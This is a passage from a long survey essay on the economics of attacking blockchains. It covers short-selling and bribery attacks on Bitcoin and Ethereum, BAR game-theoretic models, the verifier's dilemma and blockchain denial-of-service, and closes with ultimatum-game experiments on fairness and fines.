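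Market makers, the professional traders who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, have more reason to be suspicious. If they think a customer who is selling plans to break the coin, they will offer a worse price or stop trading. If everyone in the market were as rational as P and knew Ford and Böhme's argument, P might not be able to buy the bet at a useful price, so P depends on someone not expecting the attack.

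Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi (2026) study how much protection suspicious pricing gives Ethereum in *Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge*. Liquid staking services pool people's ether, have operators run validators with it, and give the depositors tradable tokens in return. The operators therefore control the stake, while others bear most of its losses. When the risk of an attack rises, buyers pay less for the tokens, which partly deters an attack. But people in liquid staking ignore the losses that an attack would impose on everyone else who owns ether, so pricing alone cannot fully restore deterrence. Carreras and colleagues suggest that robust security may need screening or permissioned participation, which would give up the openness in the first premise.

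### Getting paid

Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady applied the idea to Bitcoin in *Options and Futures Imperil Bitcoin's Security* (2024). Their attacker buys put options, which gain value when Bitcoin's price falls, then buys mining machines and rewrites recent blocks. They judged this possible and profitable because a year's trading in Bitcoin derivatives was worth more than a thousand times the $6.77 billion they estimated the hardware would cost.

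Trading volume is a poor measure of how large a bet the market can absorb. Two traders who pass a contract back and forth add to the volume each time, but the attacker needs contracts that stay open until the price falls. The value of all open contracts, called open interest, was then a little over $20 billion for Bitcoin options. If the attack cost $6.77 billion and cut the price by 20 percent, the break-even short would be about $34 billion. In a passage quoted in *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), Farokhnia and Goharshady acknowledged that buying so many options might disrupt the market, and left the question for others.

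*Sabotaging Bitcoin*, a blog post, considers an outsider who spends about $7.5 billion to get 30 percent of the enlarged network's mining power, expects the price to fall 20 percent, and wants to earn twice the cost. By the formula above, this attacker needs a short position of $75 billion (the post's figure is $83 billion). Open interest on the unregulated exchanges had peaked at about $56 billion in the preceding year, with less than $20 billion more in futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The post leaves out the options on BlackRock's fund, but even with those included, the attacker would need more than half of all open contracts.

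The attacker also has to keep the position open, perhaps for 34 days, while waiting for the attack to succeed. Suppose the attacker puts up $10 of collateral for every $100 sold short. An 8 percent rise in the price uses up $8 of it, and an exchange that requires at least $2 per $100 will then close the position and take most of what is left. By the post's calculation, if an attacker had opened a short on these terms on the first of each month in 2025, the exchange would have closed nine of the twelve before the month ended. The attacker could put up more collateral, but would then have to raise much more money.

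Even if an attack succeeds, the attacker may not be paid. Winners on these exchanges get their money from losers, who may not have enough after a sudden crash. Exchanges respond by cutting the winners' positions, as several did in October 2025 when more than $19 billion of leveraged bets failed. The largest winner from a Bitcoin crash would be an obvious candidate for such a cut. The attacker is therefore least likely to be paid after a total collapse (*d* = 1), the outcome that looks most profitable in the formula.

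### "Technical control is not cashable profit"

The most detailed attempt to measure these obstacles is *LASB* (Wang, Wu and Neumueller, 2026), a paper for the WEIS 2026 workshop. It examines whether someone already equipped to carry out a majority attack on Bitcoin could turn the attack into money. Under market conditions on 8 January 2026, it estimates that the attack would cost $24.1 billion and that the attacker could withdraw about $1.02 billion, or roughly 4 cents for each dollar spent.

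In their model, building the short position drives away the traders the attacker needs. Market makers watch for unusual selling and revise their estimate of the chance that an attack is coming. Once that estimate passes 15 percent, they quickly stop trading. In 10,000 simulated attacks, the market froze after a median of 80 minutes and no attacker made a profit.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it appears from those numbers. Wang and colleagues set its parameters using the 2022 collapse of the exchange FTX and then tested it against the same event, which they acknowledge is circular. FTX's troubles were also public, so the flight of its traders does not show that traders would recognise secret preparations for an attack on Bitcoin, let alone within 80 minutes.

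Their historical comparison does not depend on the simulation. The short they consider would add $15.3 billion to Bitcoin's open interest in a week, three times the largest weekly increase between 2020 and 2025. An attacker could build the short more slowly, but Wang and colleagues put the chance of detection over 30 days above 95 percent. That figure depends on the daily chance of detection. A 10 percent daily chance gives about 96 percent over 30 days, while a 1 percent daily chance gives only 26 percent.

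What the paper says about identity is more damaging to Ford and Böhme. P can join Bitcoin anonymously, but most markets deep enough to pay P check their customers' identities. Wang and colleagues calculate that the $15.3 billion short would need 26 separate accounts at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where regulators monitor large positions. Ford and Böhme suggested that P could use a decentralised exchange, which runs on another blockchain, but Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could take only $80 million out of such exchanges. The first premise is therefore largely false of the places where the attacker collects the money, although it is true of the network.

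Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to attackers who want a profit. They also accept that it could fail if several obstacles weakened together, for example if markets became much deeper and surveillance laxer. Smaller coins offer a possible test. The researchers score Ethereum Classic at 5 cents on the dollar, close to Bitcoin's score, but report that an attacker made around $1.1 million from it in January 2019. These findings don't contradict each other, because the score describes recent conditions. Wang and colleagues say the method would need revision if scores reconstructed for the dates of profitable attacks were also below a dollar, but the data for that reconstruction are incomplete.

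### Attackers who do not have to buy the machines

Wang and colleagues ask about an attacker who already has the equipment, but their ratio includes the cost of acquiring it. A miner who bought machines years ago has already spent that money. The miner stands to lose only the machines' remaining value and the income from honest mining.

Budish's assumptions give a rough idea of the difference. Under them, a lasting price fall of *d* (up to 40 percent) cuts the value of mining machines by 2.5*d*. An attacker whose machines are worth *H* loses 2.5*dH* on them and gains *Nd* on a short of size *N*. The *d* cancels out, so the attacker breaks even with a short of 2.5*H*. Schwab Asset Management prices a majority of the machines at $5.2 billion, so their owner would need a short of $13 billion, or $26 billion if only half the gain could be collected, as Wang and colleagues assume. Their model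 treats a short of about $6.7 billion as best for the attacker. With that short and half the gain, the owner would still lose money, but would recover about a quarter of the loss instead of 4 percent.

For a miner with worn-out machines, *H* is close to zero. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* estimates that a miner with 30 percent of the network's power would give up about $425 million in income from blocks during an attack and $1.5 billion in income over the following year. So if the price fell 20 percent, the miner would need a short position of about $10 billion to break even. The post suggests that such a miner might consider an attack as a way out of the business shortly before April 2028, when Bitcoin next halves the new coins it pays miners. This scenario resembles Hallam-Baker's bankrupt mining consortium, except that the miner also bets on a price fall. The attack would be hard to hide, because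 30 percent of the network's power would disappear from public view for an average of 17 days, and the largest drop in the previous year was 16 percent.

Bribery may be cheaper still. Newman suggests combining bribes with a short sale so that the size of the price fall hardly matters. The attacker sells borrowed bitcoins, buys the same number to cover the loan, sells those too, and then rewrites the chain to erase the last sale. The attacker repays the loan with the recovered coins and keeps all the proceeds of the short sale. This reduces the short sale needed to break even from *C*/*d* to *C*.

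Newman's formula gives an expected cost for the bribes of no more than 1,942 block rewards. At 3.125 bitcoins a block and the $95,000 price that Wang and colleagues use, that is about $577 million before fees, well under the $1.02 billion they think an attacker could withdraw. If both estimates are right, the attack would be profitable. Wang and colleagues argue that collusion in general adds coordination problems without making markets any deeper. They do not recalculate the cost, but their argument is somewhat persuasive here, because the attacker would have to make believable offers to many miners without any market maker finding out.

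### Profits from a smaller failure

Ford and Böhme's third premise requires only an observable failure, which might be much less severe than a rewritten chain. In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who makes one liquid staking pool perform badly and shorts that pool's token. Ethereum chooses its block proposers using a random number that earlier proposers contribute to. A validator can change this number, and so influence who proposes future blocks, by skipping a turn or displacing someone else's block. In simulations, an attacker with 20 percent of the stake reduced the blocks of another pool of the same size by about 8.3 percent.

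The profit from this depends on how the token's price responds. Yang and colleagues studied six pools over 1,000 days and found that higher returns from a pool tended to precede larger gains in its token's price relative to ether. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for Mantle to 0.65 for Coinbase. In simulations that combined these patterns with the costs of shorting, attacks on three of the pools made a profit more than half the time.

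The past correlation may not hold for a slump that an attacker causes deliberately, since something else could have moved both returns and prices. The attacker in the example also has to control a fifth of Ethereum's stake, which is "low" only compared with the third needed to stop the network finalising blocks. But the attacker keeps that stake, and the trade needs a market in one pool's token rather than a crash in ether. The estimates for Bitcoin by Wang and colleagues therefore do not show whether smaller attacks of this kind can be profitable.

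### Collusion without a bet

In *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023), Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, including Ford, criticise the 2019 argument for relying on financial instruments that did not exist or were not well established. They replace the short position with a contract on another blockchain, through which an attacker offers miners a share of the money from reversing a payment.

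Suppose a miner earns 10 by following the rules, 12 by joining a successful attack and nothing by attacking alone. Without the contract, nobody wants to attack first. Miners who sign the contract pay a deposit, which they lose if they disobey its terms. If the signatories together hold enough power to succeed, they must attack, and each earns 12. Otherwise, everyone keeps mining honestly and earns 10, and the signatories get their deposits back. Signing therefore never pays less than refusing and sometimes pays more.

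Universal honesty is still a Nash equilibrium, because a miner who signs alone gains nothing, but it is now a weak one, because that miner loses nothing either. The proof also assumes that a successful attack pays each miner more than honest mining. If the coin lost 30 percent of its value, the payoff of 12 would be worth 8.4, and miners whose signatures made the attack succeed would regret signing. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why, to their knowledge, no major cryptocurrency had suffered such an attack: miners fear such a price fall, coordination is difficult, and some miners may refuse out of altruism.

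*Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack that also needs no bribe. A group with most of the power ignores blocks from everyone else and shares all the rewards. If the group has 80 percent of the power, a member with 10 percent of the total collects 12.5 percent of the rewards. A public message is enough to recruit members, and joining is an equilibrium because anyone who stays out risks earning nothing. The gain comes from inside the system. Yeo and Zhang avoid the problem of a price fall by assuming the group excludes too few participants for anyone to notice.

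Yeo and Zhang think the most likely reason nobody has observed such attacks is that small ones are undetectable. That is possible, but undetectable attacks are hard to distinguish from no attacks. Their second explanation is that participants are not entirely rational. The scheme relies on miners declaring their power truthfully, and bidders in real auctions often fail to bid truthfully even when it is in their interest. If a few miners mistakenly declared false figures, the rest might not trust the group enough to join, which would protect the system.

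### Honest people attracted by money

Ford and Böhme exempt some systems from their argument. In a permissioned system, where a closed group of known members have signed contracts with each other, the threat of a lawsuit may deter P. A national cryptocurrency that verifies its users' identities could rely on the police.

Ford and Böhme also describe a "weak rationality" assumption for open systems, under which rewards attract people to the network but most of them behave honestly even when cheating would pay. They point out that, for security purposes, this amounts to assuming honesty, and the rewards only make the network grow. Under this assumption, P would fail if honest people held enough of the power, since P's bet pays only when the attack does visible harm.

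Weak rationality is a claim about how people behave, and the little evidence so far is mixed. The miners who stayed with F2Pool count against the claim. By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite reports that another pool, Poolin, lost about half of its computing power soon after it froze customers' withdrawals in 2022. The miners who left had their own funds to worry about, so their departure shows self-interest more clearly than honesty.

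Ford and Böhme's remaining advice is to build open systems that withstand arbitrary behaviour. As they acknowledge, no system can withstand it from everyone, so designers must still assume that honest participants hold enough of the power. If P can buy that power or bribe its holders, the same bet threatens this assumption too, and the system's safety again depends on how much P would have to pay and how much P could collect.

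## Models that mix honest, profit-seeking and arbitrary participants

Engineers of fault-tolerant computer systems have long divided machines into those that work correctly and those that may do anything, then proved that the system survives as long as few enough machines misbehave. Game theorists instead assume that all participants follow the rules only when they benefit from doing so. Since 2005, researchers have combined the two approaches in models that include participants who always follow the rules, participants who act in their own interest and participants who may do anything.

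### Sorting people by what they do

In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005), Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues designed a backup service whose users would store copies of one another's files. They had in mind 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations with refurbished computers. Ordinary fault tolerance works only if a limited number of machines misbehave, but every user of this service had a reason to misbehave, because storing other people's files takes up disk space. A design that assumed only selfishness could also fail, because a single broken computer might do something no selfish user would.

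The BAR model has three types of participant: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly. Rational participants maximise a known utility function and deviate from the protocol only if they gain by it. Byzantine participants may do anything, perhaps because their computers are broken or hijacked, or because they want something the designer has not thought of, such as to harm other users.

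A saboteur, a short seller with an outside payoff and an operator who misconfigures a server therefore all count as Byzantine. The term "altruistic" is just as broad. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, 2011) suggests that "obedient" would be a better word, because these people do what they are asked to do. Its example is BitTorrent users who keep sharing a file after downloading it.

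The designer must still limit the number of Byzantine participants. Aiyer and colleagues allowed for (*n* − 2)/3 of them among *n* users, or 16 among the 50 non-profits. They could justify a limit because a trusted authority would decide who joined and each member would have one identity, and they did not design the service for networks with open membership. They also counted anyone who colluded as Byzantine, so 17 non-profits that secretly agreed to save disk space would break the guarantee, even though each was only being selfish.

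### Coalitions and unpredictable players

A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out gains by a group that deviates together, and it doesn't protect against someone who deviates at a loss. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper with the same main title, dealt with both problems.

An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* players can change strategies together in a way that makes any member better off. The 2011 article uses a weaker version, in which a group breaks the equilibrium only if every member gains. The stricter version suits cryptocurrencies better, since one person may control several participants or pay others to join in.

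The 2011 article illustrates the idea with a game in which everyone chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets nothing. But two players who deviate together double their payoff, so the equilibrium is not 2-resilient.

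An equilibrium is *t*-immune if no group of up to *t* players can make the others worse off. Suppose several people are bargaining. If they all stay at the table, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets nothing. No coalition can improve on 2, so staying is resilient against coalitions of any size. But it is not even 1-immune, because if one person goes home out of boredom or spite, everyone who stays gets nothing.

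A (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium meets both conditions and also ensures that *k* colluding players cannot gain even if *t* unpredictable players help them. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

Few games have an equilibrium this strong. The prisoner's dilemma already fails at *k* = 2, since both prisoners would do better if they switched to cooperation together. The 2011 article also shows that if a system needs messages and sending one costs something, robustness is impossible even with *k* and *t* both equal to 1, however many players there are. Suppose the protocol tells Ann to send the first message to Ben. Robustness requires that Ann has no reason to deviate whatever Ben does, but if his computer is dead, she would save money by not sending the message. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrency security, notes that cryptocurrency designers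 often treat communication as free, which avoids this result.

Designers can also accept weaker guarantees. One option is to let participants gain slightly by deviating from the protocol, on the grounds that few people will write and install modified software for so little. Abraham and colleagues cite a video-streaming system in which no selfish user can gain more than 10 percent by deviating. Another option is to change what counts as a good response to unpredictable players, so that Ann no longer needs a strategy she would never regret.

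### Preparing for the worst

Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, take the second option. Their rational players judge each strategy by the worst that the Byzantine players could do to them. Let *s* be one rational player's strategy, *r* the strategies of the other rational players, *a* the protocol that altruistic players follow, and *b* anything the Byzantine players might do together. The worst-case payoff is

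*w*(*s*) = the minimum over all *b* of *u*(*s*, *r*, *a*, *b*).

The rational players are in a BAR Nash equilibrium if none of them can raise their *w* by changing only their own strategy. Replacing the original payoffs with *w* gives an ordinary game among the rational players. Reynouard and colleagues use this to prove that an equilibrium exists in every finite game whose players may choose at random between strategies.

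In their example, employees connect to their company through one of two servers. The slow server always works and is worth 1 to each user. The fast one is worth 2, but it crashes and is worth nothing if too many people connect. Suppose there are five employees and the fast server can take three. If all five are rational, three use the fast server and two use the slow one, and nobody wants to switch.

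Now suppose one of the five is Byzantine. If three rational employees use the fast server, the Byzantine one can join them and crash it. In the BAR Nash equilibrium, two rational employees use the fast server and two use the slow one. The two on the fast server are sure to get 2, because it has at most three users even if the Byzantine employee joins them. Each rational employee on the slow server prefers a certain 1 to the risk of a crash if they switched.

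This equilibrium is not robust in the stronger sense. If the Byzantine employee does nothing, a place on the fast server goes unused, and the rational employees on the slow server will wish they had taken it. The equilibrium also depends on there being exactly one Byzantine employee. Two could crash the fast server and leave its rational users with nothing, while with none, the rational employees would leave a place on the fast server empty for no reason.

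Reynouard and colleagues therefore add two tests. An equilibrium is locally stable if it survives small changes in the numbers of rational and Byzantine participants. It is globally stable if it holds for every combination of those numbers up to stated limits. The designer of a globally stable protocol needs to know only an upper limit on the number of Byzantine participants, not the exact number.

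### The verifier's dilemma

Reynouard and colleagues apply these tests to a common type of blockchain in which one validator proposes a block and the others vote on it. The network adds the block once enough validators (a quorum) have endorsed it. Validators are supposed to check the block before they vote, but checking takes computing time. A validator could save that time by endorsing every block and trusting the others to catch any mistakes, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

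Suppose a validator pays 1 to check a block and earns 10 for endorsing one that the network accepts, and every validator loses 1,000 if the network accepts an invalid block. These numbers are invented, but their proportions match those that Reynouard and colleagues assume.

| | Valid block, accepted | Invalid block, rejected | Invalid block, accepted whatever this validator does | Invalid block, accepted only if this validator endorses it |
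|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks first** | 9 | −1 | −1,001 | −1 |
| **Endorses blindly** | 10 | 0 | −990 | −990 |

Blind endorsement is better in every column except the last, where one vote decides the outcome. That case is rare. If there are 100 validators and the quorum is 67, one rational validator's vote decides the outcome only if 66 others endorse an invalid block. When the other rational validators check honestly, those 66 would all have to be Byzantine. But 34 Byzantine validators can stop every valid block by refusing to endorse it, and then nobody earns anything. Honest checking is therefore not an equilibrium under a two-thirds quorum.

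Free-riding, by contrast, is globally stable in the standard protocol. A validator can rely on the others if they check blocks honestly, and usually can't prevent a bad block alone if they free-ride. Reynouard and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between the two fields. Engineers try to make no single participant indispensable, which leaves a selfish participant with no reason to do costly work. Newman's cheap bribes to small miners exploited the same weakness in Bitcoin.

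The obvious remedy is a fine, say 1,100, for endorsing an invalid block. The fine has no effect if all the other validators are honest, because they propose only valid blocks and the free-rider never endorses an invalid one. It gives the free-rider a reason to check only when invalid blocks are frequent enough for the expected penalty to exceed the cost of checking. A few Byzantine participants can therefore make the rational ones more careful. Azouvi and Hicks describe a similar effect, which other researchers named the "fear factor", and suggest that some users may check blocks because they fear that others won't.

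Reynouard and colleagues don't want to depend on a supply of real attackers, so they add deliberate errors. Now and then, a secret draw gives a proposer the right to propose an invalid block as a trap. The proposer later reveals the proof of this right and collects the normal reward, while anyone who endorsed the trap pays the fine. Let *p* be the share of blocks that are traps, *r* the endorsement reward, *c* the cost of a check and *F* the fine. Their condition is

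*p* > (*r* + *c*)/*F*.

With the numbers above, that is 11/1,100, so slightly more than one block in a hundred must be a trap. A blind endorser then earns at most 10 per block and pays more than 11 in fines on average, so it loses more than 1. A careful validator loses at most 1, the cost of the check. Checking is therefore better whatever the others do, and it is a globally stable equilibrium as long as the Byzantine validators are too few to block everything (33 out of 100 in this example).

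Another equilibrium remains, in which no validator checks or endorses blocks. A validator gains nothing by starting alone, because one endorsement is not enough for a quorum. Reynouard and colleagues advise against fining idle validators, because an honest validator with a broken connection also appears idle.

Their equilibrium also rules out profitable deviations only by individuals, not by groups. A group could have one member check each block and tell the rest how to vote. This would save the others the cost of checking, but a Byzantine member could trick the whole group into endorsing a bad block. Paying part of each fine to whoever reports the offence would give members a reason to betray one another. This would break up the group if the game is played once, but if it is repeated, the steady savings from cooperation may be worth more than a single reward for betrayal.

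The model assumes that a check always gives the right answer. On a real network, a validator with a software bug would pay the same fine as a lazy one, much as Ethereum's slashing has mostly hit operators who made mistakes.

### Persuading miners to stop

A few Byzantine participants may do some good in the verifier's dilemma, but *BDoS* (Blockchain Denial-of-Service; Mirkin, Klages-Mundt and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which a single Byzantine participant does a great deal of harm by changing what is profitable for everyone else. The attacker wants to halt a proof-of-work currency for some outside reason rather than earn mining rewards.

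The attacker mines a block and publishes proof that it exists, but holds back its contents. Other miners know that if they find a block, the attacker will release the hidden one to compete with it. Their electricity costs the same as before, but they are less likely to be paid for a block they find. Some may switch off their machines until the attack ends. If they all do, the attacker can stop mining too, and the chain stays halted with no further running costs for anyone.

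Suppose the attacker has 20 percent of the mining power and half of the other miners' power backs the attacker's block in a race. A miner who finds a block during the stand-off then has about a 40 percent chance of being paid for it. If mining normally brings in $1.50 for each dollar of costs, it now brings in about 60 cents.

That loss alone doesn't settle the matter, because finding a block also ends the stand-off and makes mining profitable again. Mirkin and colleagues take this into account. Let *A* be the attacker's share of the mining power, *m* the miner's share, and *h* the part of the other miners' power that backs the attacker in a race. Stopping is the miner's best choice, whatever other miners do, if normal income per dollar of cost is below

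(*A* + *m* + *Am*) / (*m* + *Am* + (1 − *h*)*A*(1 − *A*)).

For a miner with 10 percent of the power, the threshold in the example is 0.32/0.20, or $1.60, so a miner who normally takes in $1.50 should stop. For a miner with 20 percent, the threshold is about $1.38, so the same income is enough to keep going. Larger miners are harder to stop because they are more likely to find the block that ends the stand-off. Using data from March 2020, when Bitcoin miners took in about $1.47 for each dollar spent on electricity, Mirkin and colleagues estimated that an attacker with 21 percent of the power could stop all rational miners.

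Altruistic miners would carry on at a loss and keep the chain moving. By the paper's formula, if miners with 40 percent of the power kept working during each stand-off, the network would produce blocks at about 71 percent of its normal rate. If they had only 10 percent of the power, it would run at about 38 percent of that rate. But their persistence also gives rational miners more reason to stop and free-ride, since others will end the stand-off for them. For a miner with 16 percent of the power facing the same attacker, the threshold rises from about $1.45 when all the others stop to about $2 when all the others carry on. A designer therefore can't assume that rational miners will follow the example of a few altruists.

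The model holds the coin's price constant, so it leaves out the losses miners would suffer if a halted currency collapsed. This matters most when everyone else has stopped, because a remaining miner with expensive machines could restart the chain alone and would have a strong reason to accept a temporary loss. The attack looks more credible as a way to slow a network than to keep it stopped for long.

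### How many Byzantine participants are there?

All of these models take the number of Byzantine participants, or a limit on it, as an input. *Permissioned Blockchain Revisited* (Zhao, 2020) divides the members of a closed network into citizens, terrorists and adventurers, and assumes that good estimates of the number of citizens and terrorists are available before the game begins. A company that runs such a network might be able to make those estimates. They would probably be harder to make for Bitcoin, which has no membership list and where one person can appear under many names.

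Watching the network doesn't reveal how many participants are of each type, because altruistic miners, rational miners and saboteurs waiting for a good moment all act the same way while honesty pays. Their behaviour differs only when their interests conflict, which may be during an attack. The numbers can also change quickly because, as Ford and Böhme argued, an outside bet can give a rational participant a reason to act like a Byzantine one. Global stability makes the task easier because it requires only an upper limit, but somebody still has to justify that limit.

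*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* shows that a lot can depend on a small estimate in its calculation for Lightning, a system for making Bitcoin payments outside the main chain. If the two parties to a payment disagree, the recipient has a limited time, typically 144 blocks or about a day, to claim the money on the chain. After that, the sender can take it back. A dishonest sender might therefore bribe miners to ignore the claim until the deadline passes.

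In the simplest version, the whole bribe goes to the miner who eventually processes the sender's refund. A tiny miner has almost no chance of being that miner, so it prefers to process the recipient's claim at once and take the fee. The paper calls such miners myopic. They want money like everyone else, but in this situation they behave like honest miners. Small miners were cheap to bribe in Newman's scheme, but they are hard to bribe here because only the miner who processes the refund receives the bribe.

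To estimate the share of myopic miners, the paper uses a website that lists the main mining pools and labels about 2 percent of Bitcoin's mining power "Other". If that 2 percent is myopic, the 144-block limit is safe against bribes of up to about 36 times the recipient's fee, but only up to about 4 times if just the 0.5 percent labelled "Unknown" is myopic. The paper calls the estimate crude, and the labels reflect how well the website can identify miners, which is only loosely related to how they would respond to a bribe.

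The framework does better with gains that a narrower model would miss. It treats applications, the communication network and block production as separate games and then connects them, so that a payoff in one can change behaviour in another. For example, when a Lightning payment passes through a middleman, his neighbours on either side can collude to complete the payment without him, let him think it has failed, and keep his fee. An analysis of a single payment channel would not reveal this collusion.

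The connections are limited because players in an application must choose their moves without seeing what has happened on the chain. The analysis also assumes that miners have a single best response to any set of transactions, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. The framework can represent people who want to hurt others or who always obey, but its results are about people who want to maximise their coins.

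Modelling the rational participants also requires an assumption about their utility function. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, found that an earlier model gave miners no reason to carry out a majority attack, although such attacks had already happened. Adding a reward for double-spending did not fix this, because the model valued distant income as highly as immediate income, so an attacker could always do better by mining honestly for longer. When they made later rewards worth less, attacking became the best choice under conditions like those of Ethereum Classic, which had suffered several attacks. The new function is more realistic, but they chose it to account for known attacks, so its match with those attacks is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

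Azouvi and Hicks concluded in 2019 that the field needed evidence about how useful existing models are in practice more than it needed new models. They noted that researchers can define honest and Byzantine participants by whether they follow the protocol, but what counts as "rational" depends on incentives outside the protocol. They also criticised models that treat a coalition as a single player, because real colluders have to find one another and agree on a plan. They suggested that cryptocurrency researchers use experiments, as economists do, to learn why models fail.

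Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied nurseries that began to fine parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they did not return to their old habits when the nurseries dropped it. A validator who faces an expected loss from every unchecked block may be more careful than a parent who faces a small charge. But in the equations for trap blocks, only the fine changes, whereas the nursery parents also changed their minds about what being late meant.

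## Experiments on fairness and retaliation

Economists have studied reactions like the nursery parents' most thoroughly with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and another, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The players usually interact anonymously and only once, so neither can profit from a reputation for toughness.

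If both want only money, the responder should accept any positive amount. The proposer, knowing this, should offer the smallest amount the rules allow. The game has other Nash equilibria, such as one in which the responder plans to reject anything below 40 percent and the proposer offers exactly 40 percent. But a responder who wants only money would not carry out that plan after receiving a low offer. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best one at every possible point in the game, even those that play never reaches.

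Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the ultimatum game with economics students in Cologne and published the results in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982). The 21 pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered a little over a third on average, and an equal split was the most common offer. When the students played again a week later, the offers were slightly lower and responders rejected roughly a quarter of them. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 later results from 37 papers in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004). The average offer was 40 percent of the sum, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers, low ones more often than high ones.

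### Why a rejection need not be a mistake

A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to stop the proposer from getting 8. Some responders may misunderstand the game, but random mistakes would lead them to reject generous offers about as often as low ones. A simple utility function can explain why they reject low offers. Suppose a responder dislikes each unit by which the proposer comes out ahead as much as losing *α* units of money. Accepting 2 out of 10 leaves the proposer 6 ahead, so it is worth 2 − 6*α* to the responder. Rejecting is worth zero, so it is the better choice whenever *α* is more than a third.

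Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found a motive that this function leaves out. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), they gave proposers only two possible offers, one of which was always to keep 8 and give 2. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 percent of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the alternative was to keep all 10, only 9 percent did. The offer of 2 was the same in both cases, so responders were also judging what the proposer had chosen not to do. Guala argued that a standard payoff table cannot represent this kind of motive, but people who act on it consistently are not making an error.

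### What makes people accept less

People punish others less when it costs them more. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested this in villages in northeast India (*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, 2011). The sums to be divided ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was about 1,600 hours' wages, and the instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer. Rejecting a tenth of the sum at those stakes meant giving up about a month's wages, compared with only 2 rupees at the lowest stakes.

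Companies run many of the machines that secure cryptocurrencies, so it also matters whether groups punish as readily as individuals. In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (1998), Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv had groups of three play the ultimatum game against other groups. The groups offered less than individuals did, and the responding groups still rejected few offers. Groups therefore came closer than individuals to the money-only prediction, but did not match it.

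Differences between societies are larger. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies for *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one of 21 offers, although most were low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused more than half of the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Rejections are therefore not always revenge for unfairness.

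### A mechanism that depends on accusations

The experiment closest to blockchain design involved fines and accusations. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested a method for getting people to tell the truth about something they know but cannot prove in court.

Implementation here means writing the rules of a game so that self-interested players reach the outcome the designer wants. In subgame-perfect implementation, that outcome is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that in most economic settings such implementation can achieve almost any goal in at most three stages. The usual method is to threaten liars with large fines that nobody pays if everyone reasons correctly.

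In the experiment, a seller made a good for a buyer. Low effort cost the seller 30 points and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer. High effort cost 120 points and produced a good worth 260, which raised the pair's combined gain from 90 points to 140. Both players saw the true value, but the price depended only on the value the buyer announced. A buyer who announced 260 paid 190, and one who announced 240 paid 175.

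A seller who thought the buyer had lied could challenge. The buyer then immediately paid a fine of 250 and was offered the good again for 5 points more than the announced value. A buyer who had announced 240 for a good worth 260 could buy it for 245, which was still less than it was worth. If the buyer accepted, the seller received the price and the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no sale and the seller also paid 250. These rules were meant to discourage false accusations, because an honest buyer would refuse to pay 265 for a good worth 260.

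The payoffs after high effort, including the seller's cost, were:

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces 260, no challenge | 70 | 70 |
| Buyer announces 240, no challenge | 85 | 55 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer accepts | −235 | 375 |
| Buyer announces 240, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −250 | −370 |

At the last step, a buyer who wants only money accepts the new offer, since −235 is better than −250. The seller would therefore challenge a lie, and the buyer, expecting this, tells the truth.

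### Revenge at two cents on the dollar

Students at the University of Melbourne played this game for ten rounds, with a new partner each time. An earlier version of the paper, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), gives the main results. Sellers chose high effort in only 57 percent of 460 trades. When the seller had chosen high effort, only 38 percent of buyers told the truth about the value, and 54 percent understated it by 60 points or less. Sellers left most of these small lies unchallenged.

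According to the online appendix to the 2021 paper, buyers who had told a small lie after high effort rejected 94 percent of the challenges. Because of the fines, the average pair made only 7 points together, whereas money-seeking players would have made 90 without the mechanism. When the students could choose whether to keep the mechanism, at least one partner opted out in 65 percent of pairs.

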